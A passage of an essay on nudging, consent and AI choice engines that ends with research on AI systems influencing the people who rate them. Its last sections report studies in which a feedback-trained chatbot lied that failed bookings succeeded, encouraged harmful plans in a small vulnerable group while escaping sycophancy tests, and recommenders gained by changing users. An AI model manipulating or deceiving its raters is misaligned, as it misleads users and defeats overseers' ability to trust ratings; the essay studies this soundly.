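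Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that the test works well when people already want the result. One of his invented characters, Luke, wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad to get his doctor's text messages. Another, Ted, wishes he could stop smoking and does so after seeing graphic warnings. To check how common such cases are, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, "large or small", and 70% said they did. That is some evidence against Sugden's guess, but it does not show that the respondents would want an app to do something about it.

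Sunstein does not deny that this is paternalism, which means influencing a person's choices for his own good, as someone else judges it. He distinguishes between correcting a person's means and his ends. A satellite navigation device is meant to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver enters the destination. If the man asks for three runs a week and the app moves his reminder to half past five, before he sits down, it corrects his means. If he asks for help to relax in the evenings and the app pushes him to run on the grounds that health matters more, it corrects his ends.

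Many goals are too vague for such a clean division. A man who asks to "be healthier" has not said whether he means a lower weight, better sleep or less back pain, and an app that turns his request into 10,000 steps a day has supplied part of the goal. Some people also care about how they reach a goal. Pettigrew notes that a person may be glad he went running and still resent that somebody steered him to it, so the test has to cover the steering as well as the run.

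### The case for AI choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) argues that AI could help people reach their own goals better than rules that treat everyone alike. He cites research in which graphic warning labels on sugary drinks led people without self-control problems to drink less, but had a much smaller effect on people with such problems. The average participant would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing the labels. An intervention can therefore change average behaviour in the intended direction and still leave people worse off overall.

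His alternative is the "choice engine", software that uses some information about a person and what he cares about to recommend an option. Car buyers are his main example. One study he cites found that buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs the same weight as 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. A choice engine could ask a buyer what he needs, rank a few cars as good, better and best, and show him when he would have to pay each cost. A similar engine might ask the man about his knees, his working hours and his son, and suggest a swim at lunchtime.

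The man could ignore the suggestion, and Sunstein wants people to keep a great deal of freedom because they care about different things. But he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that large enough losses of welfare can override. Some of his choice engines offer a plain menu, some add warnings and extra clicks, and some block options altogether.

Sunstein also lists ways these engines could fail. An engine that knows only a person's age and income may give crude advice. AI may have its own biases, including some that nobody has named yet. The designers may also want the user's money. For example, an employer's engine could enrol staff in pension plans with high fees. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten techniques and some remarks about ethics. He calls for updated consumer protection law, and suggests that it might restrict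 hidden fees and options that are plainly worse than others on offer.

In *Ethical Nudging*, Sunstein (2026) judges nudges by their effects on welfare, autonomy and dignity. Nudges deserve support if they promote at least one of these and undermine none. An app that secretly manipulated the man into running would fail this test even if it made him healthier. Sunstein also argues that ethics often requires nudging, partly because it can free people to spend their limited attention on what matters most to them. That is a good reason to let software compare refrigerators, but a weaker reason to let it decide how a man should spend his evenings, since that decision may be one of the things he wants to save his attention for.

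### Does the chooser know best?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) accepts this argument for freedom of choice and argues that a personalised choice engine can respect it. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay responding to that paper, considers a choice engine most dangerous when it works, because an AI that knows better than people do weakens a case for freedom that rests on their knowing best.

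Mill's argument has lost much less force on questions about ends than on questions about means. On means, the app may well predict that the man will skip Tuesday's run, and it may also predict which reminder would get him out of the door. It has less evidence about ends, because its records show that he watched television for two hours but not whether he was bored or laughing with his son.

Mill also argued that people develop their judgement by using it, which holds regardless of who knows best. In *Governing by Nudging*, Bresciani and Zullo (2026) distinguish between having options open and being able to reflect on them and choose among them. A choice engine can leave every option available, but if the man accepts every suggestion without thinking, it may do little for his judgement, however good the suggestions are.

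### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize the idea that economists can work out what a person would want if he made no errors. Economists who try this start with his actual choices, remove the effects of bias, and treat what remains as his true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this assumes a rational agent with settled preferences inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and they find that assumption psychologically and philosophically problematic.

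If they are right, removing the man's errors may not reveal a hidden preference for running. He may want television when he is looking at the sofa and a run when he is looking at his shoes, and there may be no further fact about which he really wants. Sunstein himself gives a case much like the school cafeteria, in which Gretchen makes no errors but switches from high-calorie meals to salads when her employer puts the salads in front. She likes both. Sugden (2017) defends his original charge in his reply to Sunstein, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*. He objects that a designer cannot use a preference that depends on the setting to decide which setting to choose.

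Several writers have tried to keep a standard of error without relying on the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, uses structural rationality, roughly the idea that a person's attitudes should fit together. Suppose the man wants to be rid of his back pain more than he wants to watch television, believes that running would cure it, and still plans to stay in. An app can point out this conflict without claiming to have found a truer self. However, he could resolve it either by running or by deciding that his back matters less than he thought, and consistency does not favour either. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences and defends a different standard for saying that people choose badly.

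In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein suggests that regulators look at what people actually choose when they are consistent, informed, actively deciding, free of bias and attentive to everything relevant. The fitness app's operator could look at users who know the health benefits and plan their week in advance. This replaces some guesswork with evidence, but someone must still decide who counts as unbiased. Those users may also differ from others in ways that affect their choices, such as not having a teenage son at home.

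### Which self is right?

Most people who think the man should run would say present bias explains why he watches television instead. Suppose a run on Monday takes away 6 units of comfort and brings 10 units of health later, and he counts anything in the future at half its value. On Sunday both amounts are in the future, so he compares a loss of 3 with a gain of 5 and plans to run. On Monday the loss is immediate, so he compares a loss of 6 with a gain of 5 and turns on the television.

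These numbers show that he disagrees with himself, but not which judgement is right. He is calm when he plans the run on Sunday, but he doesn't have to do it yet, and on Monday he knows how tired he is.

One reply is that on almost every other day, including the days after the run, he agrees with what he wanted on Sunday. But he doesn't have to endure Monday's run on any of those days, so this majority has the same weakness as three players voting to take coins from a fourth. A better reply is that the same man lives through all of the days. Each run takes 6 from his comfort and adds 10 to his health, so he gains if comfort and health matter equally whenever they come.

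Sunstein openly relies on this assumption. He notes that someone who saw his life as a series of separate selves might not owe much to the later ones, but he assumes that a rational person adds up well-being across a lifetime, with some reasonable discount. Most people would probably agree, but this is an ethical judgement that no experiment on present bias could establish. He also warns that researchers have to demonstrate the bias in each case. The man may like television more than he admits, and some studies find that car buyers pay close attention to fuel costs.

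### When the intervention changes the judge

The hardest cases are interventions that create the preference by which people will judge them. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. Had her employer enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that just as much. Either default makes her better off as judged by herself, so Sunstein concedes that the designer needs some further evidence about her welfare. He still thinks her own judgment is a useful test because it excludes any plan she would end up disliking.

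An AI that influences someone every day could change much more than which health plan they prefer. Suppose the fitness app makes the man so keen on running that he trains every night and finds his old friends dull, and he approves of the change. A streaming service might instead wear down his interest in fitness until the subject no longer bothers him, and he would approve of that too. Since later approval would justify both outcomes, an operator cannot use it to choose between them. Relying on approval also gives the operator a way to cheat, because making someone content with a result may be easier than giving him the one he wanted. Asking him may not expose this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that a person can experience such drift as a change in his own authentic preferences.

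When a choice leads someone to approve of it later, that approval can be a bad reason to make the choice, even if it is sincere. In a case Pettigrew adapts from Harman, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the danger will have passed. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has, would not exchange it for another, and will be glad of her choice, even though she should have waited.

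Forbidding every influence that changes what people want would be too strict. In an example from Sunstein, Jonathan likes to talk on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings put him off so thoroughly that he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. The change is good because using a phone at the wheel is dangerous, which was true before the warnings and does not depend on his approval.

#### Asking before and after

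The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative" for experiences that change a person's values, such as becoming a parent. She and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that the "as judged by themselves" test can wrongly approve a nudge towards one. An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after, but Pettigrew shows that this can fail as well. He puts numbers on how much a person values two possible lives:

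| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |

The unhappy parent prefers adoption at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test. But adopting leaves them with a life worth 12 by their later values, when they could have kept one worth 120.

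Pettigrew proposes combining the values a person holds at different times. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, adoption is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent. This is less than 120, so the nudge now correctly fails. For the happy parent, adoption is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying childless, so the nudge passes despite the person's initial preference.

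This formula handles the unhappy parent well, but giving it to an AI that can influence the later numbers would be risky. In the happy parent's case, the future self is so enthusiastic that adoption wins as long as that self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. An operator could therefore pass the test by making the future self enthusiastic enough. Pettigrew does allow people to give less weight to a future self they do not recognise as their own, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. He also admits that these weights are hard to discover and that many people have never settled on any.

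A person's later approval of an intervention is better evidence of improvement when it agrees with something the intervention did not produce, such as an earlier request. If the man had asked the app to help him learn to enjoy running, his enjoyment a year later would be what he requested. If he had asked only for a reminder, the same enjoyment would show that the app had changed him, and the operator would need another reason to call the change an improvement.

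### Letting a system propose the goals

Lieder's group in Tübingen has tested software that helps to choose a person's goals as well as the rewards for reaching them. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the group adapted its to-do-list algorithm to recommend which goal to pursue first. Users entered at least five goals, divided them into milestones, and estimated how long each would take. They also rated the value of each goal as a percentage of the most important thing they wanted to do in their lives. The software recommended the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour.

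The experiment had 259 participants in three groups. One group got the algorithm's suggestion, another got a goal picked at random from their own list, and the third named their most important goal for the week. People rated the algorithm's suggestions as less useful, less interesting and less far-sighted than both the random picks and the goals the third group chose.

Lieder and colleagues think that points per hour mostly favoured quick goals. Suppose a life goal is worth 100 points and takes 2,000 hours, while tidying a cupboard takes two hours. The life goal earns 0.05 points an hour. If the user gives the cupboard the lowest value on the scale, 1, it earns 0.5 points an hour, ten times as much. Its true value might be nearer 0.05, which would earn only 0.025 points an hour, but users couldn't enter a value that low because the scale ran from 1% to 100%. Users may also have underestimated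 how long the small goals would take. Although users supplied the values themselves, the way the software asked for them still misrepresented what they wanted.

The random group helps show whether people were less motivated because the algorithm chose badly or because they disliked being told what to do. People's median motivation to pursue the goal was 8 out of 10 when they had chosen it themselves, 6.3 when the algorithm had chosen it, and 6 when it was chosen at random. The last two did not differ significantly, so the loss of motivation probably had more to do with who chose the goal than with how good the choice was. All of these measures were people's own ratings, and the researchers did not follow up to see what anyone achieved.

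Satisfaction scores alone would not have revealed the failure. Users rated their satisfaction with the algorithm's suggestions at 0.61 on a scale from −3 to 3, significantly better than neutral. Users who received random suggestions rated their satisfaction at 0.57.

Better-written goals do not seem to solve the problem of motivation. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) asked 470 adults to write a reflection on their past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own, and the other half retyped word for word three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflections.

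| | Own goals | AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| How specific, measurable and realistic the goals were, among other criteria (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Sense of ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row covers the 332 people who returned for the follow-up, and relies on self-reports. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference in motivation to ownership, because a statistical analysis linked it to how much people felt the goals were their own and not to how well formed the goals were. But the AI's goals may also have suited people less well, which would lower their sense of ownership too. People with little confidence in their own abilities lost the most ownership, and they may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

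Participants in this experiment could not edit or reject the AI's goals, so the experiment tested handing the decision over completely. Lieder and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the software offers its top suggestion and asks whether the user would prefer one of its other suggestions.

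## Consent, disclosure and the freedom to leave

Someone who can turn down a suggested goal may still not know how the software will get her to pursue it. Suppose a woman lets an app help her walk more. On Tuesday it offers her 50p for an evening walk. On Wednesday it sends a reminder instead, because it infers from its records that reminders work on her after a bad night's sleep. She asked for help with walking, but it is less clear that she agreed to let the app use her sleep data to decide how to influence her.

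Consent normally counts only if a person understands what she is agreeing to and can refuse without losing something she needs. When incentives change every day, she may be agreeing to four different things:

| Consent to | In the walking app | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Walking more | What the app tries to increase, and who else gains from it |
| The method | Messages and small payments | Which kinds of influence it may use, and how strong they can get |
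| Each intervention | 50p for a walk on Tuesday | What the offer is, and that she can ignore it |
| The use of her data | Sleep and step records | Which records affect what the app does |

A user can agree to an app's goal, or to share her data with it, without agreeing to everything the app does as a result. She may want to walk more but object if the app tells her friends when she hasn't. She may share her sleep records to see a chart of them but object if the app uses them to time offers for when she is too tired to resist. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016) that even if accepting a privacy notice were valid consent to the use of personal data, it would not be consent to being deceived, which needs a separate agreement.

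Asking for consent to every intervention would be impractical. The planned ADAPT trial for cardiac patients involves 12 decisions a week for 36 weeks, or 432 in all, and asking permission to suggest a walk already suggests one. More realistically, the woman could agree in advance to the goal, the methods and the data, within stated limits, and stay free to ignore any offer or delete the app. But she must be able to delete it without losing much. If she would lose a two-year streak and all her walking records, the operator has given her a reason to keep the app that has nothing to do with walking.

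### One agreement for a system that keeps changing

Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating, using data about the person and about everyone else. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a new route from the driver's current location if the driver ignores the previous one. The learned walking messages are hypernudges, and so is an adversary that places each reward according to a player's last choice.

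Operators usually rely on one agreement at sign-up, which few people read. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. A short summary would be easier to read but would leave out the details that matter.

Even someone who read all the terms of service carefully would have trouble giving informed consent, because the operator may not know what it will do. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread through posts, and defended this by saying that the users had accepted its terms of service. Yeung replies that users could not have expected such an experiment, and that Facebook had probably not thought of it either when it wrote the terms. This problem comes up constantly with a learning system, because its designers know the list of possible messages but not which ones it will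 end up sending most often to a particular person.

After a year of payments for walking, a person may no longer want to walk without them. She would then lose more by refusing the payments than she would have on the first day, when she gave her consent.

A new agreement seems necessary whenever the app adopts a new goal, a new kind of influence or a new source of data. It would be excessive for moving a reminder from three o'clock to four. Some cases are harder to judge, such as a payment that starts at 50p and gradually rises to £20 because larger sums work better. The user agreed to payments, but probably not to ones she would find hard to turn down. A maximum payment set in the original agreement would have dealt with this.

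### Binding oneself

Consent is most convincing when the person asks for the pressure herself. Someone who expects her resolve to weaken can set a penalty in advance, knowing she will later want to escape it. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested such a contract with smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The contract did not use AI, but an app could easily offer something similar.

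Smokers who signed up opened a bank account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar. A bank employee visited most of them every week to collect further deposits. After six months, they were due to take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and those who failed or missed the test lost it all to charity. Field staff questioned a random sample of people who had received the offer, and more than 90% could describe the main terms, including the risk of losing the money, a level of understanding that few apps achieve with their terms of service.

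Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. A year after the offer, the researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Between 8.9% and 14.7% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted untested people. The offer raised the pass rate by an estimated 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, a large improvement for a cheap scheme.

Signing the contract may not explain all of the extra quitting among people who were offered it. In the last and largest round of recruitment, 515 people received the offer and 49 signed. If everyone without a test result was still smoking, about nine of the signers had quit after a year. Yet the 515 included about 15 more non-smokers than the control group's rate would predict. Even if all nine quit because of the contract, about six remain unexplained. The remainder may be due to chance, or, as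 Giné and colleagues suggest, hearing about the contract may have encouraged some people to try quitting without it.

Most signers did badly. About 66% failed at six months and lost their deposits. The average client had put in around 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income, although those who failed had deposited less. These people understood the terms, but many were probably too optimistic about themselves. An operator that now offered the same contract could tell people that two in three signers had failed, and their consent would be better informed. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was one of its advisers.)

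#### When may someone change their mind?

The bank allowed no withdrawals for six months. Such a strict rule was needed because a penalty has no effect if people can cancel it when they are tempted.

A man plans to run on Monday, but he counts anything in the future at half its value. When Monday comes, running means losing 6 units of comfort for a future health benefit that he values at 5, so he stays in. If he had arranged to lose 2 units immediately for skipping the run, he would go, because running would leave him only 1 unit worse off. But if he could cancel the penalty on Monday, he would cancel it and stay in.

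Now suppose that cancelling takes a day's notice. On Monday he cannot avoid that day's penalty, and he does not want to cancel Tuesday's, because a day ahead the run still looks worthwhile (a loss of 3 and a gain of 5). If he hurts his knee, so that each run reduces his comfort by 12 units, Tuesday's run looks bad even a day ahead (a loss of 6 and a gain of 5), and he gives notice. The notice period therefore keeps him to the plan when he is only tempted to skip a run, but still lets him leave when running is no longer worthwhile.

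This works only if the notice period lasts longer than the temptation. A day may be enough when someone is tempted to skip a run, but a smoker's craving can last for weeks. The man also needs an exception in case he hurts his knee. The bank's contract gave up to three extra weeks to clients who could not take the test for reasons such as working elsewhere, but it did not release clients who calmly decided that the contract had been a mistake. Clients could stop adding money, and many did. It is uncertain whether a person's earlier or later self judges better, so it seems wrong to let the earlier one risk an unlimited amount.

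Who receives the forfeited deposits also matters. The bank gave them to charity. An operator that kept them would earn more when its users failed, and an AI that set users' targets to raise the operator's revenue might learn to choose targets they would narrowly miss.

### Does influence have to be hidden?

People can't consent to a method they don't know about, but the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, operators who disclose a nudge will usually make it less effective.

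*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people say what treatment they would want if they were dying and unable to speak for themselves. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form came with a default answer already ticked. The defaults favoured comfort on some people's forms and prolonging life on others'. The researchers told some people about the defaults beforehand and the rest afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

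| | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolong-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning before choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warning before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| No warning at first, then told and given a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still influenced people who knew about it, though perhaps less strongly. Loewenstein and colleagues see this as good news for policymakers, who can disclose a default without losing its whole effect. But it also means that disclosure does not necessarily protect people from the influence. Those in the last row learned that the researchers had assigned their default at random and got a fresh form, and their answers still leaned towards that default. The defaults had no detectable effect on the broader question of whether to put comfort or survival first. More than three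 quarters of people in every group chose comfort.

That study involved no real consequences, but a later test used real money. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they would give up to retire carbon permits. Students gave €1.67 on average without a default and €3.24 with a default of €8. Those also told that the default might influence them and was there to encourage higher contributions gave €2.85. The drop of 39 cents was not statistically significant, but with just over 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect it if the warning had halved the default's effect.

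*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 23 publications and found that open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones (a standardised difference of 0.12). This advantage disappeared in some checks, so it may not be real, but there was no sign that openness does harm. If openness does help, perceived sincerity may be one reason. In the three experiments in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, fewer people opted out of a default when its sponsor explained it in advance, and people who got no explanation seemed to find the sponsor less sincere.

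So Bovens's claim looks wrong for defaults, at least in laboratories and online surveys. Defaults account for 88% of the results in the meta-analysis, and only two of its studies took place in the field.

#### Chatbots that argue

Other kinds of influence do weaken when people learn how they are being influenced. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 among those who saw a label saying that they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group recognised the chatbot as an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to take and an order to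 hide its aim. Some of that reduction may be a reaction to the order to hide the aim, which an honest operator would not have given.

Hidden influence can also be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The comparison does not show that openness makes an argument stronger, because the open conversation was about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise. Both chatbot experiments tested persuasion, and neither changed people's incentives.

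Whether an incentive still works once disclosed probably depends on its design. Calculated points and commitment contracts work only if people can see them. The hidden reward schedules in the choice-engineering experiments would fail if people could see them, because a player who knew where the other option's rewards were would collect them. If an operator cannot describe an incentive to someone without ruining it, that is a fairly good sign that the person would not have agreed to it.

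### Manipulation and unavoidable influence

The philosophers Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Unlike someone who faces a threat or an argument, a manipulated person doesn't know what is happening to her, so she acts on someone else's plan while believing it is her own. On this account, the app that uses sleep records to find a woman's weak moments manipulates her if she doesn't know it uses them that way.

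The case is less clear if she does know. If the app labels the offer "sent now because you are tired", nothing is hidden, so by this definition it is probably not manipulation. But she is still tired, and the advance-directive experiment suggests that the label may not help her much. An operator could disclose what it is doing and still do something objectionable.

A common reply to such complaints is that nobody can avoid influencing choices, since even a canteen has to put its dishes in some order. Yeung accepts that people always choose within limits that others have helped to set. In an example she borrows, someone who takes the last seat at a bar leaves the next person standing but does not wrong him.

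The reply that some layout is unavoidable is correct, but it justifies less than people sometimes claim. A to-do list needs an order, but the operator doesn't have to choose a new one for each person every morning from a record of what that person failed to resist. The operator could use a fixed order that everyone can see, or let users sort the list themselves. Personalising may still be better, as with a pension default that suits a person's age, but because the operator had alternatives, it has to justify personalising by its benefits.

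#### Teaching a skill instead

Boosts avoid part of this problem because they teach people a skill they can use. In the experiment with two writing projects, a boost would have taught people to divide each project's pay by the hours it takes, instead of giving them points to follow. Someone who has learned this can apply it to next month's work, ignore it, or notice that it leaves out how much they enjoy writing.

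A boost requires a person to pay attention and practise, so it is hard to boost her without her cooperation. This gives her a chance to refuse, which a default doesn't. But a boost takes effort, so it may not help the people with the least time to spare. A short lesson could teach someone to divide pay by hours, but not to plan a list of 576 tasks as the to-do-list software does, and most people would sensibly leave that to the software.

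Boosts might also help people resist influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in total. People who received a general warning that someone may have instructed a chatbot to persuade them were less susceptible to persuasion. If this effect lasts, the warning would be useful against operators that disclose nothing, but each study tested it on a single conversation.

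### Pay-setting on work platforms

Everything so far assumes that the person can leave. The paid volunteers who rated their autonomy in the to-do-list trial could stop at any time. A driver with a car loan can't leave as easily if one platform supplies most of his work and his good rating doesn't count anywhere else.

Uber used to pay its drivers by time and distance. It now sets a price for each trip in advance, and in Britain its commission also varies from trip to trip. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After dynamic pricing began in 2023, pay fell and became harder to predict, drivers waited longer for jobs, and the differences between drivers grew. According to Particle News' *Study finds Uber dynamic pricing cuts drivers’ pay despite higher fares*, average hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06,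 and Uber's share of the fare rose from a fixed 25% to an average of 29%. The pay figures allow for inflation but not for drivers' operating costs, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025).

Uber disputes the figures and says its commission has stayed stable. It has also said that variable commissions better match the supply of drivers to demand from riders, which is a reasonable aim, since higher pay on a wet Friday night brings out drivers when people need them. The study compares earnings before and after the change, so other events, such as more drivers joining, could explain part of the fall, though more drivers would not explain a rise in Uber's share of each fare. The 258 drivers also may not be typical.

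A driver's consent is almost the opposite of the walking app user's. He sees the price of each trip and can turn it down, so he agrees to each intervention, but he has no say over the method and knows little about it. In a report on dynamic pay, the British trade union federation TUC describes the system as "continually probing what rates workers will accept". If that is right, his consent to one trip can be used against him on the next. Suppose he accepts £9 because his rent is due. The system could infer that £9 is enough and offer him £8.50 tomorrow, although he never agreed to reveal how little he would take.

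Targets and ratings can add to the pressure. If a platform pays a bonus for 40 trips by Sunday, a driver who has done 36 can still refuse a bad fare, but refusing puts the whole bonus at risk. If a poor rating could get his account closed, he faces similar pressure on every trip.

*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that a foundation, Worker Info Exchange International, is challenging the system in court in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The foundation claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The Oxford study found that pay fell by £3.14 an hour. A driver would have to work about 1,690 hours a year to lose £5,300 at that rate, or 35 hours a week for 48 weeks. That is plausible for someone who drives full time, but the two figures are not independent, because the campaign group Worker Info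 Exchange helped carry out the study. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reports that the claim also includes alleged breaches of privacy law.

Better disclosure would help these drivers only up to a point. If Uber published its formula, a driver could see which trips paid badly and perhaps plan his week to avoid them. But he would still have to accept the formula or find other work. For his consent to mean much, he would need a realistic way to refuse it, such as a fixed rate he could choose instead, a rating he could take to another platform, or a union able to bargain over the rules.

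## When the AI influences the people who judge it

Bargaining over an AI's rules works only if the people bargaining can still judge the AI independently, which is harder when the AI influences their judgment.

Suppose a customer rates an AI assistant's answers from 1 to 10, and her usual rating is 6. The assistant can raise the rating to 7 by improving an answer, or to 8 by making her easier to please. Training that rewards high ratings will favour making her easier to please, even if nobody intends this and the answers are no better. A manager who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the assistant had improved more than if it had actually given better answers.

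The advantage of changing her grows if the change lasts. The assistant would have to improve ten answers to gain 10 points, while a single change that made her easier to please would gain 20 points over the same ten answers.

### Which version of the person should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by adding the person's "cognitive state" to a Markov decision process. This state includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions she uses to evaluate what happens. The AI's actions can change it, so the same action can earn a different reward once she has changed.

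In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob rates seeing them at −100. Once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing them at 100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it does best by converting him. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would want the AI never to show him such material, and the converted Bob, who would want it always to.

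Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the AI:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the AI has at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if the AI has only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to old views, or push them into a life they will dislike |
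| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Cannot help her improve on that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must leave her development as it would have been without it | Rules out helpful influence and may permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Still favours influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
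| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the values, and the AI can still push her away from them |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the AI at least as good as its doing nothing | May permit nothing at all, as in Bob's case |

An AI with the initial-reward objective can still change a person as a means to something else, even though it gains nothing by changing a judgement that it will never consult again. Suppose Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

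Carroll and colleagues compare the final-reward objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. Raters judge a response after reading it, so training can favour responses that win them over by flattering them or leaving things out.

These examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. Several of the objectives also depend on how a person would have developed without the AI, which is hard to know for someone who uses it every day. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept an AI that does very little or make an ethical judgement about which influence is acceptable. A nudge that creates the preferences by which people will later judge it is hard to assess because doing so requires the same judgement.

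### Hidden incentives

Training the AI to ignore future rewards is meant to remove its incentive to change people now for later gain, but it does not remove clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. It is also hard to guarantee that a system ignores future rewards, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied systems that change the data they will receive. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable.

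In one of their tests, each cooperative move in a game took away half a point immediately and added a full point in the next round. A program that considers only the current round should never cooperate, and a basic learning program almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In large groups, the copies often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but selection favoured copies that were collecting points from their own earlier moves.

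In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The simulation assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see, so it cannot show how much real readers would change. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among separate environments, so a copy would rarely benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the game but not in the news service.

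A company that tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best ratings makes a similar selection. It could end up favouring a version that changes its users, even if it trained every version to consider only the next reply.

### Evidence from language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, some users gave better ratings when the chatbot supported their harmful plans. It learned to encourage those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while advising the others properly. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy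 (telling people what they want to hear) often showed nothing unusual.

The chatbot was a small model from 2024, and other language models played the users. The researchers built the exploitable ratings into the simulation, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often real users give them.

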